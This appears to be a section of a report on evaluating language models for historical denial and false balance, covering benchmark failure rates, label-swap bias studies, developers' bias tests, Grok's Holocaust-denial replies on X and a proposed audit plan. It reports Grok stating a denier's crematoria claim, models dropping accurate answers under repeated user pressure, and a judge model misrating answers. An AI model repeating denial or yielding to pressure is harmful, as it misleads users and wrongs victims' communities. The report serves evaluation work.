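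Requests for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest failure rates, while requests for fact-checks, data records and textbook chapters had the lowest. A 280-character post has little room for detail, so some of the omissions probably come from the format.

### Problems with the failure rates

The absence of professional historians shows in the published examples. One has 1960 in its title but 1968 in its factual account. In another, the "distorted" account includes the claim that patriotic education requires revised textbooks, which is a value judgement rather than a denial.

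Seven countries supply 84% of the events. Guinea has 50 events, as many as Japan, and a failure rate of 38.4%. Without Guinea, the five models' average failure rate under neutral requests would fall from 17.8% to about 15.5%. Iran has the highest rate, 52.7%, but only one event.

The judges' instructions also penalize death tolls lower than the reference account's but excuse higher ones. An answer giving 400,000 deaths at Nanjing could pass, while one that relied on Hata's careful estimate of about 40,000 might fail for minimizing the massacre.

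The judges often disagreed. They put GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate under neutral requests at 8%, 17% and 28%. When the request pushed for distortion, Gemma rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the two worst models, while the other judges rated them the two best. Every judge found the large rise in failures, but the ranking of the models under pressure isn't reliable.

Five graduate students in language processing checked 30 answers. The judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time, although the students agreed only moderately with each other. The check was small, and the students weren't historians. The tested models are small or mid-sized and now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current flagship models.

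### Whether writing a requested text is a failure

Ortu and colleagues call the jump to 81–97% a systemic failure, but someone who asks for a speech arguing one side usually expects to get one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out a neutrality test for answers about US politics. The test counts carrying out such a request faithfully as neutral and refusing to engage with the requested view as a failure. It also requires models to correct false premises and penalizes them for equating strong evidence with weak.

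Which view is right depends on the claim. A model can generate an argument that the Chinese command's mistakes raised the death toll at Nanjing, because historians have defended that interpretation, but any argument that there was no massacre would have to include false statements.

People can still have good reasons to ask for a denier's argument. A teacher may want pupils to refute it, and a novelist may need a character who believes it. A model can help both by making clear whose argument it is. If asked for a ready-to-publish post that states the denial as fact, the model should decline and instead offer an attributed summary with the evidence against it.

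A user can delete the attribution in seconds, and plenty of denial is already online, so the rule won't stop a determined propagandist. It mainly helps people who sincerely believe that their country has been falsely accused and who would otherwise get fluent confirmation from the model.

The 81–97% figures come from the pass-or-fail stage, so they don't distinguish between these cases. An attributed summary that never says which account is right can count as a failure, just like a post that states the denial as fact.

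### When two tests give opposite scores

If a user asks for one paragraph supporting a claim and one opposing it, and the model writes exactly that, the answer fails in HistoricalMisinfo unless it makes clear which account is true. The same answer could get a perfect score on Creanga and colleagues' neutrality measure, which rewarded attributing each side's claims without endorsing any.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) takes a third approach, judging neutrality by whether an answer gets balanced approval from opposing sides. It applies this test only to questions of value, which have no single objective answer. It also argues that a neutral model may change people's minds, since a model that never did so would have to hide the most persuasive facts.

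For history, the kind of claim should decide which test applies:

| Kind of claim | Two sides and no verdict | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Documented fact that some deny | Fail | Whether the answer states the fact and attributes the denial |
| Incomplete evidence | Pass if the figures are defensible | Whether it gives the range and explains the gap |
| Interpretation | Pass | Whether each side gets a fair hearing, in proportion to its support among historians |
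| Naming | Pass | Whether it follows the stated naming rule |
| Credit or priority | Pass if the dated steps are right | Accuracy of the dates, then fairness on who deserves the credit |

Checking each claim for accuracy isn't enough to catch false balance. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, fact-checkers marked a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it. The falsely balanced answer about Nanjing would probably pass that check, because each of its sentences is roughly true. *NewsBench* scores neutrality separately, which would be sensible in tests about history too.

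Repeating a false claim may do some harm even if the answer correctly says it is false. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of kinds of media bias, cites research in which false positions swayed people even with a fact-check attached. So in a general answer, it is better to mention denial briefly and after the facts.

### Changing the country on the label

A model may also favour an account because of the country attached to it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 events, each involving two of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Four models received a neutral description of each event and the two countries' views of it, then chose one view or answered that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. In the first version the views had no labels. Later versions named the country behind each view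 or swapped the two names.

The results for the 14 disputes between the United States and China were:

| Model | Chose US view, no labels | Chose US view, correct labels | "Both wrong", no labels | "Both wrong", swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% | 0% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 38% | 5% | 76% |

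GigaChat-Max's answers changed the most when the labels were added, mainly by switching from the American view to "equally correct". The views were the same, so the labels must have affected its answers. The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swapped labels confused the models, but "both wrong" is a reasonable answer when an American view is labelled as China's.

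A one-line instruction can evidently create a slant much more easily than it can remove one. Adding an instruction to be unbiased barely changed GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view, which went from 81% to 83%. When told to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four models chose China's view at least 93% of the time.

Each percentage in the table comes from only 42 answers, three for each event, so a single event can move it by 7 points. The study also has no historical baseline, and a model that picks the American view may simply be right. Language models drafted some of the views before the researchers edited them, so one side's views may have been more convincing.

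Llama often answered "equally correct", which Salnikov and colleagues describe as neutrality. That could be a good answer to a question about the motives behind a trade dispute, but it would be false balance on who started the Korean War, because North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies run their own tests, mostly on current politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, covering 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing arguments, and avoided refusing. On the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

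OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model judge checked the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and opinions presented as the answering model's own. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but that figure is low partly because users ask few politically slanted questions.

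Neither company designed its test for contested history. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and cultural debates and left out web search. Anthropic also concentrated on current US politics and tested only single replies to short prompts.

Testers need to sort historical claims before applying paired requests to them. Otherwise, a model that wrote equally good essays arguing that the Nanjing Massacre happened and that it was a hoax could get full marks for even-handedness. OpenAI's definition partly avoids this problem because it penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

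The method works well for interpretations, such as how far the Chinese command shared responsibility for the death toll at Nanjing. It could also show whether a model favours some countries over others. A tester could request denials of the Nanjing Massacre and of the Soviet deportations from Bessarabia in the same words, and check whether the model refuses one but writes the other.

### Grok and the Holocaust

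The best-documented case of a chatbot repeating denial involves Grok, which replies publicly to users on the social network X. In November 2025 a user asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). Grok answered in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfection against typhus rather than for mass execution, a false claim that is standard among Holocaust deniers.

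The Auschwitz Memorial publicized the reply. Newsday reports that Grok acknowledged the error in later posts, while UNB notes that X gave no explanation. Grok's answers were accurate when the Associated Press asked it about Auschwitz that week, but a few accurate answers can't show how often it would repeat the error.

Three French ministers complained to prosecutors about Grok's posts, according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*. The prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X and said they would examine how the AI works. In February 2026 the prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, and PBS lists denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences.

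Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over the case in May. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April, and the prosecutors asked the judges to place him and xAI under formal investigation. Musk had called the original investigation "politically motivated". The case also covers sexual deepfakes and the manipulation of X's algorithm, so it may not settle how French law treats denial by a model.

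Grok had failed in this way before. Earlier in 2025, xAI removed posts in which Grok appeared to praise Hitler, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). *What is Grok?*, Marks's blog summary of press reports, adds that Grok had doubted that six million Jews were murdered and suggested that the numbers could be manipulated for political ends. The Holocaust death toll is much better documented than the Nanjing one, and a general instruction to question official numbers would not account for that difference.

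### A test plan

A developer could add these steps to the language audit of Nanjing:

1. Add an interpretation, such as the Chinese command's share of responsibility, to the audit's list of claims.
2. Write requests in several forms: a plain question, a short post, a museum label, a two-sided debate, a question with a false premise ("Who made up the Nanjing Massacre?") and a one-sided essay. For the massacre itself, ask for the essay once as a denier's attributed argument and once as fact.
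3. Use every language in the audit. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* describes a 2026 study by the Anti-Defamation League in which four leading chatbots all rejected antisemitic premises less firmly in Persian than in English. The study used only eight prompts, mostly about current events, but it is reason enough not to test denial in English alone.
4. Continue some conversations by insisting, several times, that the model is wrong. In a study covered by IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026), pressure of this kind made every model abandon accurate answers about the climate.
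5. Repeat the test with atrocities by other countries, including obscure ones. Makhortykh and colleagues found that chatbots were usually accurate about Babyn Yar but did worse on the 1941 pogrom in Lviv.
6. Have historians from both countries try out the scoring rules on a sample and revise them where they disagree. When Wilde and colleagues refined their rules for classifying sources in this way, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
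7. Report denial, false balance, softening and unfair treatment of interpretations separately. An average could hide a few outright denials behind hundreds of good answers.

Under ordinary requests, a model should never state denial as fact. If it does so at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no case in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a handy approximation:

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

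A test of 300 answers without a denial suggests that the true denial rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers, and even a slightly lower rate could produce many denials a day in a popular product. Developers therefore need to follow up complaints from users as well as run tests.

People should read every answer that a judge marks as denial, because some will be false alarms. One request in HistoricalMisinfo was for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, but it never named Kyshtym. The model's answer was bad because it invented a dam collapse, but it did not deny the nuclear accident.

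| Alarm | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A label or post omits a core fact | Too little space | Compare it with one on an undisputed event |
| A debate has no verdict | The user asked only for two sides | Fail it only if the claim is a documented fact |
| The answer contains a denier's claim | The model is rebutting it | Read the whole answer |
| The answer describes another event | The request was vague | Name the event and ask again |
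| The death toll is below the reference figure | The reference gives only one estimate | Compare it with historians' range |
| The judge marks calm wording as softening | The judge is looking for severe words | See whether the answer states who killed whom |

Judges can also miss real failures, so the audit's check of passing answers matters here too. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.
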